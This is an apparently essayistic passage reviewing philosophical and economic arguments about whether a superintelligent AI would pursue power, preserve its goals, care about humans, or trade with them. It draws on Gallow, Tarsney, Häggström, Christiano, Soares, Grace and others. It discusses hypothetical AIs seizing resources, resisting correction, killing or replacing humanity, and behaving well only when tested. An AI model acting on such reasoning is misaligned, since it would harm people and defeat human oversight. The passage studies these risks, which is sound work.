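Bostrom moves quickly from saying that resources would be useful to an AI to saying that it would be likely to pursue them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow thinks this is a mistake. A billion dollars would be useful to Gallow, who isn't pursuing it because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources or improve its own mind would delay the milk.

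To test the idea more generally, Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are set at random. Chance decides how strongly Sia wants each complete way the world could go, and no outcome is favored in advance. In a one-off decision between any two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is destroying humanity and the other is harmless.

Rationality still makes Sia somewhat more likely to choose acts with predictable results, to keep its present desires, and to choose acts that leave it more choices later. To see why it favors having more choices, suppose Sia sees five prizes, one a day, and may take only one. It takes the first prize only if it wants that prize more than all four of the others. The chance of that is one in five, so it waits 80% of the time.

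Gallow shows that wanting more choices can differ from wanting power or survival. If a safe option leads to no further choices, but surviving a round of Russian roulette does, then Sia, his hypothetical superintelligent AI, is more likely to play Russian roulette than to take the safe option. An outcome can also be more likely than another and still be improbable. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either.

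This is a good objection to anyone who claims that rationality alone makes catastrophe the default. It is less reassuring about a particular AI, because no developer will choose an AI's desires by Gallow's lottery. The lottery assigns values to possible worlds without any pattern, so Sia has no special reason to want more of anything. An AI built to prove as many theorems as possible would want more theorems, and more energy would help it prove them. Gallow accepts the lottery for the sake of argument and ends by calling for empirical work on what AI systems will want.

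The philosopher Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to the original claim. His *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines power as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, including gambles between outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and extends the range in every direction, any rational agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose it, and will even take a small risk to reach it. Having more money or energy comes close to being such a position. Survival usually does too, under the idealised assumption that a surviving agent can choose to do nothing and so bring about the same outcome as its destruction would have.

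However, most real choices open some possibilities and close others. An example adapted from one of Tarsney's proofs has four possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others with a chance of one in six. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest should rule that outcome out. This guarantees a good result, while the other option would leave a one-in-six chance of the outcome it hates. An agent that wants only one outcome should raise its chance to a half, because ruling out another would raise it only to a third. Neither option gives more power in a sense that would predict what both agents do.

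Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Someone who can bring about almost any outcome doesn't have to give up much, so most goals favour seeking such power unless the agent is already doing very well or would lose a great deal by trying. The exception might well apply to an AI far stronger than humanity, the case discussed here, but probably not to one among many AIs of similar strength.

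Even then, one agent can have power without taking it from another. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's power. But the example works only because the friends are willing to defer to each other, and an AI that gives humans zero weight would defer to them only when that served its goal.

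Other philosophers have attacked narrower parts of the argument. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, claims that the argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that the existing accounts don't support the frightening conclusion. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an AI has one fewer reason to stop people from correcting it, but it still has the same reasons to want energy.

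The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that an AI might want power, but not enough to exterminate anyone. Their example is a country, which can seek power without destroying every competitor. This is a fair point about AI in general, but they explain the country's restraint partly by saying that it may care at least modestly about foreigners. An AI that gives human welfare zero weight would lack that reason for restraint.

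### Goals that can be satisfied

However, an AI might want only a modest amount of something. It might stop once it had enough, and the rest of the Earth would be no use to it.

Bostrom considers an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them again in case it had made a mistake, then build better instruments and recount them. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the AI has nothing better to do and checking has no downside, it never has a reason to stop.

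Whether the AI minds using resources matters a great deal. Suppose success is worth 1 to the AI, the initial chance of a mistake is one in ten, and each check makes a mistake ten times less likely. The first check is then worth 0.09, the second 0.009, and so on. If the AI dislikes using the resources for each check by 0.000001, the fifth check is still worth making, at 0.000009, but the sixth, at 0.0000009, is not. Developers who could give an AI even a slight dislike of using resources might therefore keep its resource use small, though whether they could do so reliably is a separate question.

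Yudkowsky's reply in the MIRI essay is mainly about the developers. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, the company would count it as a failure and build another. Companies want systems that can cure cancer, and a system that gives up easily won't do that. He compares the systems companies want to the chess engine Stockfish, which defends every pawn without having feelings about pawns. A version that gave up a few pawns when it was certain to win would be possible but no simpler to build, and training AI on harder and harder problems tends to produce the tenacious kind.

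A contented AI might also build an ambitious one. Suppose an AI will accept any plan that gives it a 99% chance of reaching its target. One such plan is to build a second AI that pursues the target relentlessly, and this may take the least effort. Benson-Tilsen and Soares raise the same problem for *satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's idea of an agent that accepts any option good enough to pass a threshold. A satisficing AI therefore isn't guaranteed to be safe, though it might choose a gentler plan that also passes the threshold.

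The argument about developers also has a gap. It assumes that companies could keep building AIs after the first superintelligence existed. A contented AI that wanted its 32 paperclips to last would have a reason to stop them, because a more ambitious successor might melt the paperclips down. So Soares's argument about rivals can apply even to an AI that has no use for the Sun or the biosphere. People would then be in danger only because they might build the next AI, and they might survive if the contented AI found it easier to take away their chip factories than to kill them.

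### Ants, wild animals and horses

People have long been far more powerful than ants, and ants still live almost everywhere. If the analogy is good, perhaps humanity would survive a superintelligence in the same way, losing only an occasional settlement.

Ants survive partly because killing all of them would be enormously expensive and would gain people nothing. They live on very little, in places that people aren't using. They also need roughly the same air and temperatures as people, so they benefit when people look after their own surroundings. A machine doesn't need breathable air, and might prefer less oxygen because oxygen corrodes metal. People also need much more than ants do. If machines took the oil fields, the power stations and the best farmland, modern agriculture would fail and billions could starve, even if the machines ignored everybody who was left.

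Larger wild animals are a closer match to humans than ants are, because they also need a lot of space, and they have done worse than ants. *Human domination of the biosphere* attributes the loss of native species to people turning their habitats into fields. According to a University of Georgia article, people have reduced the living matter on Earth by almost half in 2,000 years. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The Biomass Distribution on Earth*, found that humans now weigh about ten times as much as all wild mammals put together.

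These losses are incomplete, which gives optimists some support. Much of the world is too cold, dry or steep to be worth farming. But better technology makes more places worth using, and an AI that could run on sunlight and rock would have fewer reasons to leave deserts alone. Some of what remains also survived because people care about wildlife and set land aside for it, rather than being indifferent to it.

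Horses show what can happen when *C* falls. While people needed them for transport, getting rid of them would have meant a great loss. After the car arrived, their numbers dropped sharply. Yudkowsky mentions the glue factories, but a population can also shrink without any killing if owners stop breeding replacements. He also observes that a horse's work isn't always worth the hay it eats, which is a problem for any hope that people could survive by trading with an AI. Soares adds that the horses that remain after they stopped being useful are there because some people like having them.

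## Whether an AI would care about people at all

So far, the AI's weight on human welfare, *w*, has been assumed to be zero. Premise 2 of the parking lot argument requires *w* to be zero or very close to it, which is far from certain. A very intelligent machine might work out that people matter. Its makers might build in concern for people, or it might acquire some by learning from human behaviour.

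### Why intelligence might leave goals open

Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis by considering a wider range of possible minds. The brains of the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill would have the same layers and the same kinds of neuron, however different the two people seem. Even an alien would have evolved, so we could guess that it cares about food, injury or its young. An AI need not care about any of these, and its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

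The main step of the argument is that a search for the best plan works the same way whatever the plan is for. Better route-finding software, for example, finds faster routes for ambulances and getaway cars alike. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold complicated goals, and a highly intelligent mind that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

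Bostrom's thesis gets some support from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who held that a belief never moves anyone to act without an accompanying desire. If so, an AI could know every fact about human suffering and be unmoved. The thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate action on their own, because a strong enough desire could override them, or a very intelligent machine might never form them.

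All this concerns what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes the move from this modest claim to a much bolder one about how likely hostile AI is, and the criticism is fair. Bostrom also wrote in 2012 that it would be easier to build an AI with a goal like counting sand than one with human-like values. That is less obvious now that developers start by training their models on huge amounts of human writing.

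### Two senses of intelligence

Immanuel Kant thought that reason requires a fully rational agent to treat persons as ends in themselves and never merely as tools, whatever else it wants. If he was right, a superintelligence that started out wanting paperclips could reason its way to respecting people. Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* (2015) describes Kantians as expecting the desires of rational beings to converge as they learn more. A commenter objected that Kant's moral law is purely formal and points to no particular end. But respect for persons doesn't require shared ends, because the AI would only have to rule out some ways of reaching its own.

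Bostrom replies that a machine could be superintelligent without being rational in this fuller sense. He borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thinks this is irrational, and it's hard to disagree, but the man could still be excellent at planning, for example by scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays. An AI that irrationally failed to care about people would likewise be no worse at outwitting them.

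This reply faces an objection that Müller and Cannon (2021) raise against the whole case for AI risk in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. The case needs a machine clever enough to escape human control, which people usually imagine as having human intelligence, only more of it. Humans can ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis, however, is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill in serving a goal that somebody has supplied. If "intelligence" changes its meaning partway through the argument, the conclusion doesn't follow.

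Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved program for the board game Go. Pessimists, they say, accept that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and even conclude that it should kill everybody to improve its chances, but never seem to accept that it could think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon argue that a program that could reason only about the game would be harmless, and that one that could also reason about bribery and power cuts should be able to ask whether winning matters.

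The mathematician Olle Häggström answered Müller and Cannon in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021). He agrees that the Go program could consider every thought on their list, but considering a thought doesn't mean accepting it. A more intelligent agent is less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, for example. An agent uses its present goal to judge whether another goal is better. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead will judge by which choice leads to more paperclips, so it will nearly always keep its present goal.

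In odd cases, an AI can best serve its goal by giving it up. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that can read a paperclip maximiser's code. It offers to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips for ever if the maximiser converts to protecting ecosystems, and threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it comes across if the maximiser refuses. The maximiser converts because it calculates that doing so will result in more paperclips.

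Müller and Cannon's own illustration supports Häggström's view. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and general intelligence to a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. But the general still wants to win the war. Pessimists likewise expect a superintelligence to be flexible about its instrumental goals while keeping its final goal.

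People sometimes change their final goals, though, and not always under threat. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), suggests that our deepest drives are more stable than they look, since nobody reasons their way out of wanting to breathe. Dung also points to *reinforcement learning*, in which developers train a system by rewarding certain results. They can choose almost any reward, and the system can become excellent at earning it. Some game-playing systems learned to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely, and becoming more skilled only made them better at this.

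Häggström's argument works best for an AI with one clear goal. An AI with a mixture of values has more basis for reflection, because it can use one value to criticise another, as people do. Häggström mentions a possibility, which the researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out to him, that reflection leads AIs with many different starting goals to a limited number of final sets of values. Developers would then have to start the AI near a good set. That would be easier than specifying its final values exactly, but they would still have to find out what the good sets were.

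### Whether moral truths would move a machine

There might be a standard of "better" that doesn't depend on anybody's goals. Häggström sets out three conditions that must all hold for such a standard to change the AI's mind, and calls them together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Objective moral truths must exist (*moral realism*), a sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and knowing them must compel the agent to act on them (a strong form of *moral internalism*).

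Internalism, the view that moral judgements motivate those who make them, looks like the hardest part to establish. A superintelligent Go player could correctly work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments and leave the world with less pleasure, and then do it anyway because it cares only about Go. Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 65% of the specialists in metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Only 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, so at most 41% can favour both views. The true figure is probably lower, because realists are more likely than other philosophers to reject internalism.

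Dung argues that internalism wouldn't protect anyone even if it were true. Imagine a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers on why killing is wrong but feels no reluctance to kill. Internalists can accept that such a person could exist, but they would deny that the professor *genuinely judges* killing to be wrong, since a genuine judgement would come with some motivation. Similarly, if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everybody into paperclips, internalists would conclude that it hadn't made a sincere moral judgement. This seems to me a decisive objection to using internalism to predict how an AI would behave, because a rule about what counts as a moral judgement doesn't give a machine any motive to act morally.

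Suppose the AI were motivated by moral truths. *Against Coercion* (2026) says that moral realism would give humans and AI a decent chance of agreeing on values, but that the AI would then follow the objective values whether its designers liked them or not. Those values might not favour people. Häggström recalls that Bostrom considered the possibility that morality requires producing as much pleasure as possible. An AI that acted on this would rebuild matter into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains fall far short of that. Bostrom proposed a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe would be used to maximise pleasure.

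The essay from Oxford University Press raises a similar worry about machines that people have already made friendly. Such a machine might discover that humans don't matter and reluctantly disregard them. Moral insight could therefore lower *w* as well as raise it.

### Whether smarter minds are kinder

A more everyday version of the hope needs no theory of moral truth. The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh, writing in Arab News in 2026, says that the most intelligent people one meets also tend to be among the kindest, and asks whether a superintelligence would find cruelty and domination self-defeating. On Liron Shapira's podcast Doom Debates, the AI entrepreneur Craig Kaplan argued that an intelligent entity becomes more thoughtful as it becomes smarter. People who see a nice flower, he said, don't wipe out all the flowers just because they can. (Kaplan still puts the chance of doom at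 10%.)

People do destroy flowers to build parking lots. Part of Rafizadeh's case also concerns *C* rather than *w*, since an AI that avoided violence only because it is inefficient would change its behaviour if violence became efficient.

In a short summary of *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung repeats a better argument from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Very few great scientists supported the Nazis, although large parts of the German population did, which suggests that intelligence helped the scientists see what was wrong with Nazism. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish and had little choice, and the Nobel-winning physicists Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark were enthusiastic Nazis. The scientists also had human brains, so intelligence may have helped them act on sympathies they already had. That would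 tell us little about an AI that starts without those sympathies.

The philosopher Peter Railton offers a reason to think that an AI would start with some concern for people. Citing the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, he suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what is ethically relevant may depend on each other. If so, removing the ethical part from a capable AI might damage the rest. Dung replies that this would give the AI moral *ability*, which it might have no wish to use. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) likewise calls it unrealistic to separate intelligence from values absolutely, and notes that perception, learning and reasoning evolved. But they also evolved in predators such as tigers, so a link between intelligence and *some* values is much easier to believe in than one between intelligence and kindness to other species.

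### Building care in

If intelligence doesn't make an AI care about people, developers could try to build that care in. At a conference in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed giving AI something like a mother's instincts (Fortune, 2025). Futurism's *Mommy Issues*, quoting CNN's coverage, reports that he called a mother with her baby the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. In Toronto the following year, he said developers must make AIs "care more about us than they do about themselves", which would be a very high *w* (BetaKit, *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*). He also called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far".

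A superintelligence might be able to rewrite its own code, so it could delete an instinct to care about people. Hinton addressed this problem in a talk at a science festival in Tenerife on 20 October 2026, which ABC Color covered in *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026). He said that a mother whose baby cries at night may long to sleep, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows the baby would suffer. He argued that developers should design the AI to feel the same way about its own concern for people.

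By Häggström's reasoning about paperclips, the stability that makes a bad goal so hard to correct would also protect a good one. An AI that already cares about people can predict that they would do worse if it stopped caring, so it has a reason to continue.

But the AI must first care about people, and Hinton hasn't said how to make it do so. Maternal care took a very long time to evolve, and it is mostly directed at a mother's own young. Developers would have to train it into an AI and then check that they had succeeded. Hinton warned in Tenerife that an AI might detect when it was being tested and behave well only then, much as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. He doubts that people have much time left to intervene while they still understand what the systems are doing.

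### The case for a little kindness

People might survive even if an AI cared about them far less than a mother cares about her child. In an online exchange in 2023, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop methods for training AI on human ratings, argued with Soares about whether an AI that had taken over would have any concern for people. Christiano asked what share of its resources an agent would spend on giving weak creatures what they want, simply because they want it. He called this "kindness", and he was interested in shares as small as a millionth or a trillionth.

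Christiano argued that human kindness clearly exceeds a millionth. Humans kill cows to get something else they want, but not for arbitrarily trivial reasons, and many care a little about what actual cows would like. Humans are also the only example we have of a highly intelligent species. Christiano took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% confident that an AI's kindness would fall below a trillionth, at least a million times less than ours. He asked why they thought humans were so unusual.

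One possible answer is that we ask about kindness because we happen to have it. Humans like ice cream, but that doesn't imply that half of all aliens do. Christiano replied that kindness is different, because any species about to build a powerful AI, kind or not, would wonder whether the AI would spare it.

Christiano also thought that messy minds have more chances to be kind. Suppose an AI has 300 separate preferences, each with a 1% chance of including some regard for weak creatures. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If either all the preferences include it or none do, because the same training produced them, the probability is still 1%. The probability for real systems is presumably somewhere in between, but nobody knows where.

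Training might also lead an AI to care about people, because developers train models to imitate people, who are somewhat kind, and reward the models for behaving kindly. Yudkowsky listed around ten accidents that made humans kind, such as their need to trade favours and their habit of using empathy to predict each other. Christiano thought the list counted against Yudkowsky's view, because if that many different things can make a mind kinder, other minds will probably have their own sources of kindness.

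He found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution made people kind before they were smart enough to notice when kindness didn't benefit them, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. If kindness often reduced the AI's reward, training would eventually remove it. But this would happen only if kindness were a real handicap in training, and spending a trillionth of one's resources on it hardly is.

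People spend more than a millionth of their resources on protecting animals but vastly more on farming them, so human kindness has not protected chickens from farming. A small preference in people's favour helps only if the AI has no larger preference that conflicts with it. Christiano limited his claim to an AI with no such preference, one that would destroy people only because it had another use for their atoms. He disagreed with people who treat death as nearly certain, but he still put the chance that an AI takeover kills billions of people at around 50%, and thought a takeover would probably be a serious and irreversible mistake even if nobody died.

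### Many ways to care slightly

Soares granted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying existing people's preferences in precisely the right way, there was a decent chance that they would enjoy their future. But he doubted that it would do so in the right way. It might grant every wish literally, so that only the most careful wishers ended up alive and well. It might also have no good answer to whether satisfying a baby's preferences includes letting the baby grow up.

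He wasn't sure that humans have this sort of kindness either. He said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into beings that understood friendship. Humans who met a young alien species would probably want to improve it too. An AI's kindness would be mixed with its other preferences in the same way, and those preferences could be very strange.

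Yudkowsky and Soares developed this answer in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book. They point out that even people who love nature might eliminate the mosquitoes that kill children. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might similarly alter what it preserved. Or it might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might also count all living things nearly equally as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. They offer these cases as illustrations and don't predict any of them.

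They also distinguish an AI that shares all human values but gives them a low weight from one that shares only some of them. The first might set aside a small, pleasant part of the universe for people, but the second might not. For example, an AI that shared everything except our liking for novelty could give people the same perfect day over and over. So a model that behaves well 95% of the time isn't necessarily close to caring about people.

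Christiano thought this made kindness sound much harder than it is. If ordinary people try to help a creature and find that it hates the help, they try something else. They don't need a complete theory of its deepest wishes to work out that it would rather not die. Another participant added that someone afraid of doing harm could leave the creature alone. Soares answered that the creature might agree to each step and still end up somewhere it would have rejected at the start.

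Christiano has the stronger argument on whether people would stay alive. Few human preferences are as common or as easy to detect as the wish not to be killed, and most of the scenarios that Yudkowsky and Soares describe include living people. During the exchange, Soares came to think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people alive but warp them, though he still mostly expected them to die. Yudkowsky and Soares are more convincing in doubting that the survivors would have a good life, let alone one with dignity.

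Oliver Habryka, who also took part, raised a different objection: the kindness Christiano describes is directed at creatures that already exist. After some reflection, an AI might see no reason to favour them over better ones it could make, just as someone who loves dogs in general may buy a puppy instead of taking in a stray. If its idea of a human came from the internet, its ideal human might be something people wouldn't recognise. Such an AI could care a good deal about humanity, as it understood the word, and still replace everyone alive.

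### What a trillionth would buy

A *share* of a trillionth is not the same as a *weight* of a trillionth, which was too small to save the people on the earlier building site. To set aside a fixed share, an AI needs preferences with diminishing returns, so that the first resources spent on people count for more than the last ones spent on its main goal. Suppose it has total resources *R*, spends *x* of them on people, and values the result as

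(1 − *s*) ln(*R* − *x*) + *s* ln(*x*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The value is highest when *s*/*x* = (1 − *s*)/(*R* − *x*), which gives *x* = *sR*. This AI spends exactly the share *s* on people, however small *s* is. Christiano's other picture, of a mind as an economy in which a few of the members are kind, gives much the same result if each member controls its own budget.

Suppose that the AI does set aside a share, and that it has enclosed the Sun, which gives out about 380 trillion terawatts.

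| Share for people | Power | Compared with the sunlight reaching Earth |
|---|---|---|
| A trillionth | 380 terawatts | about 1/450 |
| A billionth | 380,000 terawatts | about 2 times |
| A millionth | 380 million terawatts | over 2,000 times |

Human bodies use about 800 gigawatts in total, and a trillionth of the Sun's output is over 400 times that. Growing food takes much more power than bodies use. If crops turn half a percent of the light that falls on them into edible energy, feeding eight billion people takes 160 terawatts of light. Everything else people now use energy for adds about 16 terawatts. With a trillionth of the Sun's output, the AI could therefore keep everybody alive in artificial habitats, with lamps over the fields, and have more than half of that power left.

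An AI that stuck to a trillionth couldn't leave the Earth as it is, because about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the planet, roughly 450 times the budget. It would have to move people into habitats before it blocked the light. Scanning their brains and storing the results might take fewer resources, but Soares says most people he meets would count that as death. With a billionth, the AI could let the Earth keep its sunlight and still have power left over. That fits Christiano's remark that at a billionth he didn't think humans would have to die at all.

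An AI with 450 stars like the Sun could also light the Earth with a trillionth of their combined output. Even with only one star, it could give the Earth its share early. A trillionth of the Sun's output over the next five billion years equals about 11 million years of ordinary daylight on Earth. But an AI in a hurry to expand might value its first few years of energy far more than the rest, in which case early sunlight would be what it least wanted to give up.

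The hardest period for people would be while the AI was still confined to Earth. If it left them a trillionth of the sunlight reaching the planet, they would have 170 kilowatts, only enough to power 1,700 human bodies.

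## Whether humans would be worth trading with

An AI that felt no kindness might still keep people alive if they were useful enough. Whatever people would have gone on supplying counts towards *C*, so their work could make removing them not worthwhile for the AI. Optimists often add that people would always have something to sell, however far the AI surpassed them. They base this on a result the economist David Ricardo published in 1817.

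### What comparative advantage guarantees

*Comparative advantage* is the ability to make something at a lower cost in other goods forgone, even when the other party is better at making everything. Yudkowsky explains it in his essay for MIRI with two imaginary countries:

| | 10 hot dogs | 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania needs 50. Suppose Freedonia bakes 60 buns and trades 30 of them to Sylvania for 15 hot dogs. Freedonia spends 16 hours on the buns and 9 on the other 15 hot dogs it needs, for a total of 25 hours. Sylvania spends 45 hours making 45 hot dogs and no buns. Both countries eat as much as before and work less, even though Sylvania is slower at making both foods.

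For each hot dog it makes, Freedonia gives up 2.25 buns it could have made in the same time, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5. Both countries therefore gain if Sylvania trades hot dogs to Freedonia for between 1.5 and 2.25 buns each. In this example, they trade at 2 buns per hot dog.

If Freedonia became a thousand times faster at making both foods, making a hot dog would still take it as long as making 2.25 buns, and the same trade would still save it time. But the trade would save 3.6 seconds instead of an hour, so it would not be worth making if it took four seconds to arrange.

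Ricardo's result compares trading with being left alone. It doesn't address whether one party could do better still by robbing or replacing the other. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a short forum post, gives an example using energy. You need 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a cat video. If you make a video and swap it for two hamburgers, you save 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10. But if the AI took the 10,000 joules you use to make one video, it could make 500 videos.

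The post supposes that you could make 100 videos a day and that the world will last only one day. A hundred swaps would save the AI 1,000 joules, while robbing you would bring in a million, so robbery is worth a thousand times as much to it as trade. The post concludes that the AI would try to rob you even if its chance of success were one in 50,000, but this ignores the trade that the AI would give up by trying. If an attempt ended the trading, it would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were better than one in a thousand, which is still low enough to put you in danger.

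Countries seldom face such a lopsided choice between trade and conquest. As the post points out, most of a country's value is in its people and infrastructure, and an invader has to win over the people and rebuild the infrastructure. Land can be taken without doing either. Yudkowsky's example is the European settlement of the Americas, where the labour of Native Americans wasn't necessarily worth more to the settlers than the land they lived on. The two sides traded on a large scale, for instance in furs and deerskins, but the settlers still took most of the land.

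A seller also has to offer a better deal than the buyer can get elsewhere. In the MIRI essay's example, someone hopes to get $77 from Bernard Arnault for an Oreo cookie. Even if Arnault would get more than $77 worth of pleasure from the cookie, he won't pay that much when he can buy the same one for less in a shop. To earn their sunlight from a superintelligence, people would have to use that sunlight to make something the AI valued more than what it could make with the same sunlight itself.

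### Why people do not trade with ants

People who doubt that an AI would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade With Ants*, Grace (2023) replies that ants could do plenty of work worth trading for. They could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, dig tunnels, carry glue to cracks and chase other insects off crops. People can't get this work by force, because attacking the ants would gain them only some dirt and a few crumbs.

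Grace also estimates what ants would charge. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million would eat 2 kilograms, or about $3 worth of sugar. She raises this to $5 a day because the ants would probably want more than just enough food to survive in exchange for giving up foraging. To estimate the value of their work, she uses a colony of meat ants that takes weeks to strip a carcass. If the carcass is a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot and the job takes three weeks, the colony moves about 70 grams a day, which she guesses is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour, so the ants would be a bargain even if her estimate were several times too generous.

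Grace concludes that people don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate. Ants may also lack the necessary concepts, or the memory to keep a promise they made five minutes ago. If people could tell the ants in a kitchen that leaving would earn them a plate of honey, both sides would gain. An AI would be able to talk to people, and Grace doubts that it would need its most advanced ideas to strike a bargain as simple as "Go over there and we won't kill you."

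She is right that weakness doesn't make a creature useless. But a deal with ants to leave the kitchen is worth making mainly because they are a nuisance and killing them takes effort. People could likewise agree to leave in exchange for payment from an AI, but it would pay at most what removing them would cost, and they would then need somewhere else to live.

Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* partly in reply to Grace. He argues that an AI will stop trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into "an even better trading partner". He compares people to cows, which farmers keep partly because nobody can yet turn the same matter into something more useful. If laboratories learn to grow meat cheaply, the number of cows may collapse, as the number of horses did after the car.

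Grace had already conceded much of this. Ants can do many things humans can't, whereas AI systems will probably eventually be able to do everything humans do. People would then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to people, and she wonders whether AI might keep wanting to trade with ants for longer than with us. But she sees no reason why AI must become able to do everything at the same time as it becomes very powerful, so people might keep some niche uses for a while. Both could be right, because Soares is describing the limit of technology and Grace is describing the period before AI reaches it.

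### When work no longer pays for food

Whether trade can keep people alive depends on how much the AI would gain by using the resources that sustain them for something else. A human body runs on 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day. At the half-percent crop efficiency assumed earlier, the field that feeds one person needs 480 kWh of sunlight a day. Solar panels that convert a fifth of that light would produce 96 kWh of electricity a day from the same land.

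Suppose the person works for the AI and gets the use of the field in return. The AI won't pay more for the work than it would cost to have a machine do it. In this table, the machine's electricity includes a share of the energy that went into building it:

| Electricity a machine needs to do the person's daily work | Most the AI would pay for the work | Effect on the AI of taking the field and using a machine |
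|---|---|---|
| 480 kWh | 480 kWh | loses 384 kWh |
| 96 kWh | 96 kWh | none |
| 24 kWh | 24 kWh | gains 72 kWh |
| 2 kWh | 2 kWh | gains 94 kWh |

In the first row, the person is worth keeping. In the third, the field could power four machines that each do as much as the person, while a day's pay would rent only a quarter of the field. In every row, the person may still have a comparative advantage at something.

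In general, let *V* be the most an AI would pay for a person's work, which is never more than the cost of the cheapest other way to get it done. Let *U* be the person's upkeep, meaning the land, energy and food that sustain them, valued at what the AI could otherwise do with them. Trade alone can support the person only if

*V* ≥ *U*

If *V* is smaller than *U*, an indifferent AI gains *U* − *V* by taking the resources that support a person, minus any losses from removing that person. In the earlier comparison, *G* is *U*, and *C* is *V* plus those losses. Soares's better trading partner becomes available at the same point, because once a machine can do the person's work with resources worth less than *U*, the resources that support one person can support more than one replacement.

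AI could also make food cheaper, which would lower *U*. A commenter on the forum post *Why I'm worried about job loss* thinks the outcome depends on which falls faster, wages or the prices of the goods people want. But upkeep can't fall to zero, because even a perfect process for turning electricity into food would have to supply the 2.4 kWh a day that a body burns. The brain uses only about a fifth of that, so human-level thinking is physically possible on much less energy than a human needs. People also have to eat during the hours when they aren't working.

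People may have already survived competition like the kind they would face from AI. In *AGI will not make labor worthless*, Maxwell Tabarrok observes that population growth, cities and global communications have made ordinary workers compete with tens or hundreds of millions of people who are better than them at any task. Ordinary workers' incomes still rose, because even a genius can't work on an assembly line and teach at a university at the same time. Tabarrok expects human-level AIs to face constraints too, and therefore to trade with humans.

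However, a genius eats about as much as anyone else, whereas the resources that feed one ordinary worker could support several machines that do better work. One commenter objected that comparative advantage guarantees work but does not ensure "that work will provide enough for me to eat". In a follow-up essay about horses, Tabarrok accepted that higher wages are not guaranteed in every case. Another commenter argued that if AIs were perfect substitutes for people and needed fewer resources, the resources that sustain humans would be better used to run more AIs.

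Ricardo's result still protects anyone who can live off their own land, because they can refuse any trade that would leave them worse off. In the third row, someone who owned the field could keep farming it, or rent it out for 96 kWh a day and earn up to 24 kWh more by working. They would be safe as long as the AI respected their ownership. Someone who needed to rent the field would have to outbid the AI for it.

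### Whether scarce computing power would protect wages

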